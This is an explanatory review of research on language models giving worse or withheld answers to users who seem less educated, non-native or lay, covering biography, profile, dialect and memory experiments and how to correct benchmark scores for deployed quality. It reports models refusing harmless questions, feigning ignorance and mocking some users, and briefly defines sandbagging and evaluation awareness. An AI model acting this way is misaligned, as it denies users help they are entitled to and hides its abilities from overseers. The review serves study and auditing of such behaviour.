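# When AI models answer non-experts worse: what it means for oversight, testing and audits

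## How a model's answer can depend on who seems to be asking

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Its answer to a question depends on the numerical parameters set in training and on the text it is given, called the input or prompt. The prompt usually contains more than the question. It may include a remark about the user's job, the earlier part of the conversation, and instructions from the company that runs the product. Any of this can change the answer, and in several experiments it changed whether the answer was correct, on questions that have the same right answer for everybody. User-dependent answer quality is a difference in the correctness or completeness of a model's answers to the same question, caused by what the model infers about the user.

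*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) was an early demonstration that a model's answer can depend on who seems to be asking. The researchers put 1,817 multiple-choice questions to three models, either alone or after a short first-person biography. One question asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs. Anthropic's Claude Opus answered correctly when the question came alone and when it followed most of the biographies, including that of a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate. It declined only when the biography described a foreign user with little schooling. It replied that the question had nothing to do with interests such as fishing and old cars, and that the subject was a matter for a doctor. The researchers had told the model to reply only with one of the answer choices, so the refusal also broke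 an instruction.

A biography like this is a user profile, a short description of the user placed before the question. The baseline is the no-profile condition, in which the model gets the same question with no information about the user. Comparing the two shows that the profile caused the refusal, which would otherwise look like ignorance or general caution about medical topics.

### The cues

A stated background is the easiest cue to study, because a researcher can add or remove it. It can make answers worse even when it doesn't suggest that the user is uneducated. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) paired factual questions with unrelated user profiles. With no profile, a model correctly named the Danube as the river that flows through the gorge known as the Iron Gate. When the user was an orthodontist who mentors students, the reply was that an orthodontist's knowledge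 lies in dentistry, as though the profile described the model. When a professional swimmer from Colombia asked who invented the hovercraft, the reply was only that the question did not seem related to swimming. Both failures came from the mismatch between the user's background and the topic.

Users can also supply a cue in an earlier conversation. Many assistants now have a memory, which stores notes about a user and adds them to later prompts as ordinary text. The prompts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, contain a list of memories about the user, followed by an instruction to personalise where relevant and a note that the core answer to a factual question may be the same for everyone. Models may not follow this guidance. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, found that assistants often bring irrelevant memories into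 the prompt, where they interfere with how the model interprets the request. Memories also tend to persist. The test memory in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) has a field for demographics and an instruction to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicts them, a rule deliberately copied from deployed systems. If a memory like this records a wrong guess about someone's schooling, that guess could accompany every question the person asks afterwards.

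Spelling and fluency are harder to isolate, because a badly written request may also be unclear. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, used a model to translate Chinese speakers' chatbot requests into English at several chosen levels of skill. They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The models did not copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but they gave worse answers to less fluent requests. Each step down on a four-step scale for one dimension of fluency lowered answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. By comparison, a tenfold increase in model size raised quality by about 0.21 points.

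This evidence is recent and covers a wide range of models, but it doesn't establish that answer quality depends on who seems to be asking. All the tasks were writing tasks, such as summaries and fiction, and the grader was another language model whose scores agreed only moderately with those of two human raters (a correlation of 0.55). More importantly, one of the dimensions with a larger effect was content, which covers how relevant and well developed the ideas in the request are. A thin request gives any reader less to work with, so some of the loss could arise even if the model inferred nothing about the writer.

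Vocabulary and the level of the question also affect how expert a user seems. Someone who asks about "myocardial infarction" sounds more expert than someone who asks about a heart attack, and a question that only a specialist would think to ask suggests a specialist. An expert voice is wording or stated background that makes a questioner seem skilled in the subject, and a novice voice is wording or background that makes them seem unskilled. Either can mislead. Cao and Huang (2026) point out in *Clarify User Expertise* that anyone can paste a jargon-heavy question from the web and look like an expert. It therefore helps to distinguish perceived expertise, which is how knowledgeable the user appears to the model, from how knowledgeable the user is.

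### What models represent about the user

Each of these cues could affect the answer separately, through its own associations. There is reasonable evidence that the cues also contribute to something like a shared estimate of the user inside the model.

The older evidence relies on probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. If a probe can recover the user's education from the activations, then the activations carry that information. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with accuracies above 0.9. This evidence now looks weaker because, in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier that saw only which words and letter sequences a conversation contained, with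 no language model involved, reached 0.97 on education in the same kind of data, against 0.96 for the published probe. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model has an estimate of the user. The same caution applies to *It's How You Ask* (2026), where probes on Llama-3.2-3B distinguished two styles of wording almost perfectly (0.988, with chance at 0.5) and the gender of a sign-off name much less well (0.717). Style is present in every sentence, so we would expect the activations to carry it.

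Intervention is a better test. If researchers change the supposed estimate, leave the text alone, and the answer changes, then the estimate is doing some work. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, did this for expertise in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They wrote sentences in an expert voice ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and in a novice voice ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic"), averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted:

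$$\mathbf{e} = \overline{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{expert}} - \overline{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{novice}}$$

The result $\mathbf{e}$ is a direction in the space of activations. To steer the model while it answered a work-related question, they replaced the activation $\mathbf{h}$ at a middle layer with $\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{e}$. A positive $\alpha$ raised the reading level of the answers and a negative one lowered it, by amounts that varied with the occupation.

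Fuentes and Mueller measured the average of two readability formulas, which use factors such as syllables per word, words per sentence and the share of words a fourth-grader would not know. These formulas cannot detect false statements, so the experiment shows that a model's representation of the user's expertise affects how it writes, but does not show whether it affects accuracy. Fuentes and Mueller also found that mentioning only the user's race or income could shift the user's position along the expertise direction. The shifts did not favour the same groups in every model, and the reading level of the answers varied with income but hardly with race or gender.

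The best evidence for effects beyond style is from Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. For each of some 58,000 conversations and adversarial prompts, they asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as education and intent, and recorded the probability it gave each option. They then trained two maps. The first compresses the model's internal state at the end of a conversation into 128 numbers. The second writes those numbers into a copy of the model that has not been given the conversation, so that the copy gives the same answers about the user.

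Once this works, a researcher can edit the 128 numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, edits flipped 78% of the model's answers about the targeted attribute, against 13% for random changes of the same size. The edits also flipped 37% of its answers about the other attributes. Still, when Holmov and colleagues changed the user's inferred intent but kept the request the same, refusals changed.

Probes that they trained on stated cues, such as a sentence giving the user's gender, scored 0.99 out of 1 on other prompts with stated cues but 0.43 on natural conversations. A model may represent a user who states their background quite differently from one who reveals it in passing, so results from tests with stated user profiles may not carry over to natural conversations.

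### How unreliable the estimate is

Models do not necessarily judge their users well. Cao and Huang gave GPT-4o the same question five times and asked it each time to place the asker on a five-level scale from novice to expert, or to reply "unknown". They measured agreement between runs with Fleiss' kappa, scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions from many subjects, agreement was 41 with a plain instruction, 28 when the model was asked to reason step by step, and 36 with a method built for estimating expertise.

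Some of the higher scores are misleading. On a second set, ARC-MCAS, the specialised method scored 72 because it replied "unknown" 94% of the time. Taking a majority vote over several samples makes answers more stable, and it raised agreement on both sets, but the answers can still be wrong.

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and the questions came from benchmarks, with no real user asking them, so "unknown" was often the sensible reply. The study also asked for an explicit verdict, which is different from the internal state that Holmov and colleagues edited. Still, the result makes sense, because one question rarely contains enough to tell a physicist from a computer scientist who is new to physics. If the model's treatment of the user depends on such an unstable guess, the same person could ask the same question twice and get answers written for different levels of expertise. Cao and Huang propose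 having the assistant ask the user. With an average of 1.2 questions, their system estimated expertise nearly three times as accurately, mostly in trials with simulated users.

### Four things that get confused

When a model answers an apparent novice differently, the difference may be harmless. An answer can use shorter words and more examples and still contain the same facts. Akpinar and colleagues consider this appropriate but argue that the factual content should not depend on the asker. Under this requirement, called content invariance, an answer's facts and conclusions stay the same for every user, while its wording and level of detail may change. The requirement is not always easy to apply, because simplification usually removes something. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) scores answers at five levels of complexity separately for jargon, information and length, and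 expects all three to fall as the level falls. Removing jargon does the reader no harm, but removing information matters when the missing fact would have changed the reader's conclusion, and a readability score doesn't show whether that has happened.

In a plainer failure, the model gives a novice a false answer but gives the true one to someone else, or when the prompt doesn't indicate who is asking. Akpinar and colleagues saw this with profiles that suggested a low reading level. The Claude Sonnet models they tested often gave these users incorrect answers or steered them to simpler material.

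A withheld answer is a refusal or claimed ignorance on a question that the model answers correctly for another user, as in the ovulation case. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 pairs of answers, chosen because the model was right in one condition and wrong in the other. In 868 pairs, the model claimed not to know something that it had answered when given no profile. In 206, it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user, and in 65, because of something suspicious in the profile. For example, when a skilled safecracker asked which country's parliament is known as the Vouli, the model refused to help with illegal activities. These categories overlap. The person asking can at least see that the model withheld an answer, but an observer who sees only that conversation cannot distinguish this from a real gap in the model's knowledge.

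Most people in AI safety now use "sandbagging" to mean deliberate underperformance to hide an ability, for instance so that a safety test will not reveal it. The word causes confusion because Perez and colleagues, in a 2022 paper that Poole-Dayan and colleagues build on, used it for models that endorse misconceptions when the user appears less educated. That older sense describes user-dependent quality. The two call for different checks, since strategic sandbagging should vary with signs that someone is measuring the model's ability (sensitivity to such signs is called evaluation awareness), whereas user-dependent errors should vary with signs of who the user is.

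A model's answers can vary in quality between users without any intent on the model's part. A question with a user's biography attached is a different input from the question alone, and nothing in the way a language model works guarantees the same output for both. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest some ordinary causes. A model can absorb prejudice about non-native speakers from text written by people. Developers also train models on human ratings of answers, and raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. The same training might discourage a model from answering people it could mislead. The researchers did not test these explanations, but any of them would produce the refusals they saw.

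### A trait has to reach the input

A person's traits can affect a model's answer only if they reach the model's input, so a study of "non-experts" is exposed to this effect only if its prompts reflect those traits.

When a rater compares two finished answers to someone else's question, the rater's education may affect which one they mark as better, but it can't change those answers. When the same person chats with the model and then judges what it said, everything they write becomes input, including their misspellings, their choice of words and the follow-up questions that show what they didn't understand. An error in their final judgment could then come from the person, who failed to spot a mistake, or from the model, which gave them a worse answer than it would have given an expert.

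Many arrangements fall between showing the model who is asking and hiding it. In some projects, raters write the prompt themselves before comparing the replies, so their wording can reveal something about them. Participants who paste a prepared question reveal nothing about themselves in the first message, but begin to with the second. An account with memory switched on can carry someone's history into a session where they type nothing revealing. Experts are affected too, because the model responds to what its input suggests about the person, so a cardiologist who types a hurried question in lay terms may get the layperson's answer.

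The distinction matters for scalable oversight, the methods for supervising a model that knows more about the task than its supervisors do. In some of these methods, a non-expert supervisor questions the model directly, so the way they write affects the evidence they judge.

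## How large the measured gaps are

The published gaps in accuracy range from undetectable to 45 percentage points. The largest come from 2024 models and from user descriptions that few real users would write. Newer models have also lost accuracy, mainly in tests that reworded the question and gave no information about the user.

### The biography experiment

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. AAAI, a large academic AI conference, published the paper in 2026, but the models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers used multiple-choice questions from two sources, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They marked each reply as correct, incorrect or refused.

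The main experiment used biographies of four characters, with four runs of each. The characters were the Harvard neuroscientist, an astrophysicist from Mumbai with imperfect English, a Texan called Jimmy who "didn't get much schoolin'", and Alexei, from a Russian village, with little schooling and broken English. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated characters and for the non-native speakers than with no biography. On SciQ, only Claude was clearly less accurate for the less educated characters. GPT-4's drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

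These characters differ in several ways at once, so the researchers also wrote two matched pairs of biographies, one American and one Iranian. The biographies in each pair had the same hobbies and very similar wording but different levels of education. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Test | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
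|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4 | SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Claude failed on about 4 in 100 science questions with no user biography, and on about 31 in 100 when the biography described a less educated Iranian. The failure rate rose by four points for a less educated American and by less than one point for an educated Iranian, so most of the increase came from the combination of the two traits.

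GPT-4's scores barely changed in this experiment, but they fell in another test that used six biographies of less educated people, one man and one woman from each of the US, Iran and China. Its SciQ score was 96.2% with no biography and between 93.1% and 94.1% with one, depending on the biography. The drops were only two or three points, but they were statistically significant, and they mean that GPT-4 failed at least 50% more questions than it did with no biography.

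When a study has only one or two biographies per group, some of the gap between groups may come from the particular biographies. Every biography in the table lowered Llama 3's SciQ score by at least 11 points, and the educated American's lowered it nearly as much as the less educated Iranian's. With a different set of biographies, which the researchers adapted from real PhD students' web pages, Llama scored about 90% for educated Americans, slightly above its score with no biography. Two descriptions of an educated American therefore produced scores more than 20 points apart. Claude's scores also varied with the particular text. It scored 69.3% on SciQ for one less educated Iranian and about 80% for two others.

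Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% with no biography and 3.01% for less educated Americans. GPT-4 refused almost no questions from anyone, and Llama refused about 2% with or without a biography. Claude refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on subjects including nuclear power, anatomy, drugs and the 9/11 attacks. Refusals lower the accuracy scores in the table just as wrong answers do, but the refusal rates combine both tests and several biographies, so we can't tell how much of the 26-point fall on SciQ came from refusals.

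The researchers also read the refusals by hand. They found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, and in under 1% of those to highly educated users. The 43.74% is a share of refusals, not of all replies, as MIT News' *Study*, the university's own account of the work, also reports.

Some of the mocking replies seem to come from confusion about whose voice to write in. When a user with a background like Alexei's asked how to beat inflation, Claude answered as the villager, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." A model can easily mistake an unlabeled first-person biography for a character it should play. A real product would usually mark clearly which text describes the user, so this kind of failure could be rarer in practice than in the experiment.

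Perez and colleagues measured something similar in 2022. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, that study compared only users described as "very educated" and "very uneducated", used only TruthfulQA, and tested models that were not publicly available. It also reported no result without a user description, so a gap between the two groups could mean that the model did worse for uneducated users or better for educated ones.

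### Profiles that help and profiles that hurt

Akpinar and colleagues covered more models and more kinds of user. They took up to 1,000 questions from each of five tests and removed any that a classifier labeled subjective. The tests were TriviaQA (general knowledge), SimpleQA (short factual questions that models often get wrong), PubMedQA (biomedical research questions answered with yes, no or maybe), GPQA (expert-level science) and TabFact (statements to check against a table). The six models were three versions of Claude, two versions of Llama, and DeepSeek-R1. In all the main results, the models also had an instruction to answer objectively, so the gaps below remained despite this simple remedy.

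The researchers first compared profiles that fitted the question with profiles they drew at random. For a question about a German biologist's education, the fitting profile was a trainee in his field and the random one was an aspiring shipbroker. With random profiles, Claude 3 Sonnet, the oldest Claude model tested, fell from 87.6% to 60.0% on TriviaQA and lost more than half its score on PubMedQA. Newer models lost less. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 each dropped three or four points on PubMedQA and less than one on TriviaQA. Fitting profiles sometimes helped, raising PubMedQA scores from 40.2% to 47.6% for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 45.1% to 47.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

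For the three Claude models, the researchers also varied how credulous the user was. A typical credulous user was a casual Wikipedia reader who never checks sources, and a typical sceptical one was a historian who accepts nothing without primary documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

| Test | Model | No profile | Random profile | Credulous | Sceptical |
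|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Claude 3 Sonnet | 87.6 | 60.0 | 49.4 | 78.3 |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
| SimpleQA | Claude 3 Sonnet | 12.2 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| SimpleQA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.5 | 31.4 | 14.5 | 16.0 |
| PubMedQA | Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2 | 18.1 | 29.4 | 31.4 |
| PubMedQA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2 | 44.1 | 41.4 | 39.7 |

The newer model's TriviaQA scores are all within two points of each other, but its SimpleQA score halved for credulous users, and its PubMedQA score fell by about 12 points. The improvement from the older model to the newer one is large on questions that the newer one usually answers correctly and much smaller on questions that it often gets wrong.

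Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as badly for the demanding historian (the sceptical column) as for the trusting Wikipedia reader, which complicates the idea that the model gives worse answers to people it takes to be naive. One possible reason is that profiles mentioning whether the user checks sources make the model less willing to guess. On SimpleQA it was right less than a third of the time even with no profile, so many of its attempts must have been guesses or near-guesses. If it guessed less, it would lose some answers it had been getting right by luck. The accuracy figures can't separate this from a real loss of knowledge.

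Users' stated authority had mixed effects on accuracy. On SimpleQA, Claude 3 Sonnet was right 10.4% of the time for low-authority users, such as a high school student with a science project, and 8.4% for high-authority users, such as a specialist historian. It was also more accurate for low-authority users on TriviaQA and PubMedQA. On GPQA, which needs specialist knowledge, it did better for high-authority users, at 37.8% versus 33.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant differences by authority on any of these tests. All these users had some reason to ask the question, which seems to have mattered more than their level of authority. The low-authority profile raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's PubMedQA score from 53.2% to 57.6%.

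The reading-level profiles came closest to the pattern that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 31.0% on PubMedQA for users with a low reading level and 40.8% for advanced readers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about five points lower on GPQA for low-level readers than for advanced ones.

Withheld answers account for much of the damage from random profiles. Besides the claims of ignorance and irrelevance described earlier, the model's answers mentioned the mismatch between person and question in 565 of the 2,000 answer pairs examined. In 229 pairs, the model withheld an answer because of the purpose it assumed the user had. For example, when the profile described a retired friend of a Salvation Army officer, the model replied to a research question about Parkinson's disease that a medical professional should answer it. The model took on the user's identity, as it did with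 the orthodontist, in only 35 pairs, so role confusion explains few of these failures.

### How far the profile results carry over

Nearly all the results above depend on an explicit description of the user, and the descriptions are unusual. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a language model to write most of their biographies and acknowledge that such models caricature people, which may exaggerate their results. Few people would give personal details like these before asking a question about, for example, the water cycle. Akpinar and colleagues wrote plainer profiles but also put them directly before an unrelated question. Both studies therefore partly measure how well a model ignores irrelevant text.

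Multiple-choice tests also distort the measured gaps. They make correctness easy to score, but they can't detect when a true answer leaves out a warning. They can also understate the gap for a strong model, which may pick the right letter for everybody and still give some people a less complete explanation.

### Dialect, weak English and vague questions

The user's writing is a more natural cue, because everyone who types a question supplies it. But if answers get worse, that may be partly because the question is harder to understand.

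*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) converted multiple-choice questions from standard American English into other varieties of English. It tested mostly small models, such as Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, and the best known was GPT-4o-mini. On questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, Singaporean and African American English lowered accuracy by 5 to 16 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 7 to 20 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. These ranges overstate the average loss because a model's score on questions it has already answered correctly can only fall, and a model that guessed some of those answers would get a few wrong on a second attempt even if the wording stayed the same. Average accuracy over all the questions also fell, but by less.

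The strongest recent evidence concerns non-native English. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, used software to rewrite test questions as beginners with eight different first languages might write them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 85.7% on the original MMLU questions and between 68.8% (Arabic speakers) and 73.7% (French speakers) on the rewritten ones. Typos did much less harm on this test. GPT-5.2 still scored 80.8% with the highest level of typos added to otherwise standard English. These results suggest that the problem is not limited to models from 2024.

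There is reason to doubt that the model's idea of the user caused most of the drop. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, all four models in the study scored about 19 to 22 points lower on the rewritten prompts, including two with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 probably wouldn't lose as much as a small, older model unless the rewriting had damaged some of the problems. But damaged text can't explain everything. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, GPT-5.2 fell from 78.4% to 64.3% on the rewritten prompts, while DeepSeek-V3.2 fell only from 74.7% to 74.1%, so the instructions were evidently still clear enough for one model to follow. Liu and colleagues also chose the lowest level of proficiency to make any effect as visible as possible, so most non-native speakers should see smaller drops.

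The writing-task study by Zhou and colleagues used milder variations and reported milder losses. Human raters gave a sample of its translated prompts 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, so lost meaning is less of a concern there. Among requests with closely matching content, better spelling and punctuation, richer vocabulary and fuller content still went with better answers. Better organisation made almost no difference, while better grammar went with slightly worse answers. Poorly organised requests also tended to get poorly organised answers, which most hurts users who write a weak draft and want a strong one back.

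*How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) tested prompts that ask a model to translate text. Spelling errors had the largest effect, while simplified sentences and phrasing typical of second-language speakers caused no significant loss. The errors mostly made models worse at following instructions, for example by adding unwanted text, and had little effect on the translation. The difference from Liu and colleagues' MMLU results may arise because a translation prompt is a short, familiar request that a model can understand from a few words, whereas every detail of an exam question can matter.

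Novices may also leave out information, which can raise error rates on its own. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and removed the name of the person or thing each was about, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about "this chief". Five recent open-weight models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise usually guessed. Their error rate on attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The test involved no user profile or dialect. A study that compares novices' own questions with experts' will include this loss of accuracy.

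*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used real conversations instead of artificial rewriting. It placed each of 8,011 chatbot conversations, held by 1,396 people, before a set of new questions on medicine, law, government benefits, politics and pay. In some of these areas, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B changed their answers to more than half the questions depending on whether the earlier conversation came from a Black or a White user, or from a woman or a man.

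Kearney and colleagues tested whether answers were consistent between groups, not whether they were correct, so the result does not show how much worse anyone's answers were. Each question was tested with thousands of conversations, enough for a statistical test to detect very small shifts, and for medicine and law the researchers had picked the questions on which the model was least certain. The conversations differed in subject as well as style. The experiment does show that ordinary chat history can change answers to unrelated factual questions, even when users state no biographical details.

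### What is known about current models

No published study appears to have tested whether the frontier models of autumn 2026 answer less correctly when the user seems less educated or less expert. The nearest evidence comes from slightly older commercial models and from open-weight models.

In *StabilityBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 models. On HealthBench, a medical test, and on a test of whether a model resists harmful requests, they simulated a conversation with a user before asking the question, varying the user's first language, education, insurance status and assertiveness. Separately, they inserted misleading hints into the questions of four tests and reported considerable losses on three of them.

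The main measure for the simulated conversations is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. Like the dialect figures, it is biased upward, and any conversation before the question could contribute to it, whoever the user seems to be. Kondrup and colleagues therefore also counted changes in both directions and found even more of them. This suggests that the answers were unstable, with some improving, more than that they consistently got worse. The results are good evidence that recent commercial models still respond to context that shouldn't matter, but weak evidence that they respond to low education in particular.

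Sadi and colleagues tested stated identity directly, and they published their predictions before scoring the answers. They asked five models 50 harmless medical questions, either with no introduction or with a line presenting the user as a patient, a physician or a researcher. They expected a difference between lay and expert users but found none in length, with answers averaging 259 words for patients and 268 for physicians. Users who gave no identity got 188. On a set of questions about safety, answers to physicians and researchers were no less likely to carry a warning than answers to anonymous users. The team had also planned to score how complete the answers were, which is the more important comparison, but did not do so. Still, if the models had been treating patients as much less able readers, we might expect shorter answers for them.

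The 26-point figure for stated backgrounds is not a good estimate for current models. GPT-4 hardly showed the effect in the matched pairs, and random profiles lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's TriviaQA score by half a point, compared with 28 points for its predecessor. Better training seems to remove crude failures, such as refusing to name a river because the user is an orthodontist. On routine factual questions, a current frontier model probably has a gap of a few points at most. The gap could be larger on questions that the model can answer only some of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still lost half its score on such questions, and nobody seems to have published the equivalent test on its successors.

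Badly written questions probably still get worse answers, given GPT-5.2's results. No one has measured how much of this loss comes from the model's idea of the user and how much from the question being harder to read. Results from one developer's model are also a poor guide to another's. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 scored within a point of each other on SciQ when given no information about the user, but 26 points apart when the same biography preceded the questions.

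## What a score on expert-written questions says about ordinary users

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Specialists write most of the questions or take them from exams, so the questions tend to be in correct English and include every detail the answer depends on. The score therefore estimates how well a model answers people who write like examiners. If the model answers other people less well, the score overstates deployed quality, which is the average quality of the model's answers across its users and the ways they ask.

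### Weighting each group by its size

To calculate deployed quality, we divide users into groups and measure the accuracy that each group receives on the same questions. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of users and receives accuracy $A_g$, deployed quality is

$$Q = \sum_g w_g A_g$$

where the shares add up to 1. If $T$ is the test score, the overstatement is

$$T - Q = \sum_g w_g\,(T - A_g)$$

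Each group's contribution to the overstatement is its share multiplied by its shortfall, so a small group can account for most of the total if the model serves it badly enough. Users should be grouped by how they appear to the model, even if that differs from who they are. It also makes sense to base the shares on questions instead of people, since someone who asks fifty questions a day receives more of the model's answers than someone who asks one.

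The matched biographies that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested can serve as an example, with invented shares. Suppose that 50% of users seem to be highly educated Americans, 40% less educated Americans and 10% less educated Iranians, and that the test questions read as if a highly educated American had asked them. For Claude 3 Opus on the SciQ science questions, deployed quality is

$$0.5 \times 94.10 + 0.4 \times 91.70 + 0.1 \times 69.30 = 90.66$$

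The table gives the same calculation for both of the larger models on both tests, in percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Test | Score for the highly educated American | Deployed quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | SciQ | 94.10 | 90.66 | 3.44 |
| Claude 3 Opus | TruthfulQA | 76.50 | 74.49 | 2.01 |
| GPT-4 | SciQ | 95.40 | 95.72 | −0.32 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 79.93 | 79.61 | 0.32 |

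The 3.4-point overstatement means that Claude fails on 9.3% of questions instead of 5.9%, counting refusals as failures. Less educated Iranians are a tenth of the users but account for 2.48 of the 3.44 points. The result also depends on which biography represents them. With one of the study's other less educated Iranian biographies, the overstatement falls to 2.4 points.

GPT-4's SciQ score needs no correction. The model did slightly better for the less educated American than for the educated one, so the weighted average is 0.3 points above the test score. That difference is well within the range of chance, which can move a score near 95% on 1,000 questions by about 1.3 points either way.

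The choice of $T$ can matter more than the shares. For Llama 3 8B on SciQ, the same shares give a deployed quality of 70.0%. The test understates this by 2.6 points if $T$ is the score for the highly educated American, and overstates it by 18.7 points if $T$ is the score with no biography. Published benchmark scores normally come from questions with no biography, so that score is the right baseline for correcting them. With that baseline, the test overstates quality on SciQ by 4.9 points for Claude and 0.5 for GPT-4. But the overstatement then includes the drop caused by adding any biography at all, which accounts for most of Llama's fall.

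### When nobody knows the shares

Someone outside the company that runs a product will rarely know who uses it or how they write. But deployed quality is a weighted average of the groups' accuracies, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. In the example, if the three groups cover all the users, deployed quality on SciQ is between 69.3% and 94.1% for Claude and between 95.4% and 96.2% for GPT-4. A tester who doesn't know each group's share of users should report this range, whose lower end is the score of the worst-served group. The shares hardly matter for GPT-4 because its range is so narrow, but they would be worth finding out for Claude.

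Even rough limits on the shares narrow the range a lot. If less educated Iranians make up between 2% and 15% of users, and the rest are Americans in any proportion, the range for Claude shrinks to between 88.3% and 93.6%.

Shares taken from a census may not fit a chatbot's users, who differ from the general population. When the survey *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) weighted its answers to match the general population instead of AI users, its estimates moved by 3.6 points on average, and the share of people whose main assistant was ChatGPT fell from 58% to 52%.

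If a tester compares twenty groups, the lowest score will probably be low partly by chance. The tester should therefore test that group again on new questions before publishing a score for the worst-served group.

### Three sources of the gap between test and use

The calculation so far assumes that every group asks the same questions and that a correct answer from the model leaves the user with a correct belief. In practice, ordinary users ask different or vaguer questions than the test does. User-dependent quality may then make the answers worse. And users may misread or ignore a good answer. If $U$ is the share of users who end up with the right answer, the whole gap is

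$$T - U = \underbrace{(T - N)}_{\text{different questions}} + \underbrace{(N - V)}_{\text{user-dependent quality}} + \underbrace{(V - U)}_{\text{misread answers}}$$

$V$ is the share of the model's answers that are correct when users ask in their own words. $N$ is the share that would be correct if the same questions, with the same information, were asked in a neutral voice that revealed nothing about the user. Estimating $N$ requires rewriting the users' questions without adding or removing facts. The rewriting would also fix poor spelling, which can make a question harder to read, so $N - V$ is, strictly speaking, an upper limit on user-dependent quality.

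The three need different remedies, so separating them is useful. A model can ask for missing details when a question is vague, but that does little for a user who gave all the details and got a worse answer because of a biography.

Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, tried to remove the effect of missing information. They had language models rewrite questions from three benchmarks in the style of 1,200 invented people. They then used a language model to check that the correct answer still followed from the rewritten text, and discarded the questions that failed. For comparison, they also had the questions rewritten in standard American English. Most of the invented people's styles led to worse results than the standard prompts, and some did badly with nearly all ten models tested. In some cases a model could confirm that the prompt contained the necessary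 information and still answer wrongly. Vagueness is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it is unclear whether the models were reacting to the apparent writer or just found the text harder to process.

Much of the loss in accuracy with real users seems to happen before they have an answer to judge. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave people multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and morals and asked them to find the answers by talking to a chatbot in whatever way they liked. They then looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own but that people using it got wrong. In over 300 such conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer 36% of the time, a wrong one 21% of the time, and no clear answer 43% of the time. In 69% of them, the person's first real message did not closely copy the question, and it often left out critical information.

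So misread or ignored answers explain roughly a third of these failures. The other two thirds come from a mix of different questions and answer quality that varies with the user. The missing information suggests that different questions account for more of them, but the study didn't test neutral rewrites of the questions, which would settle it. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o sorted the failures.

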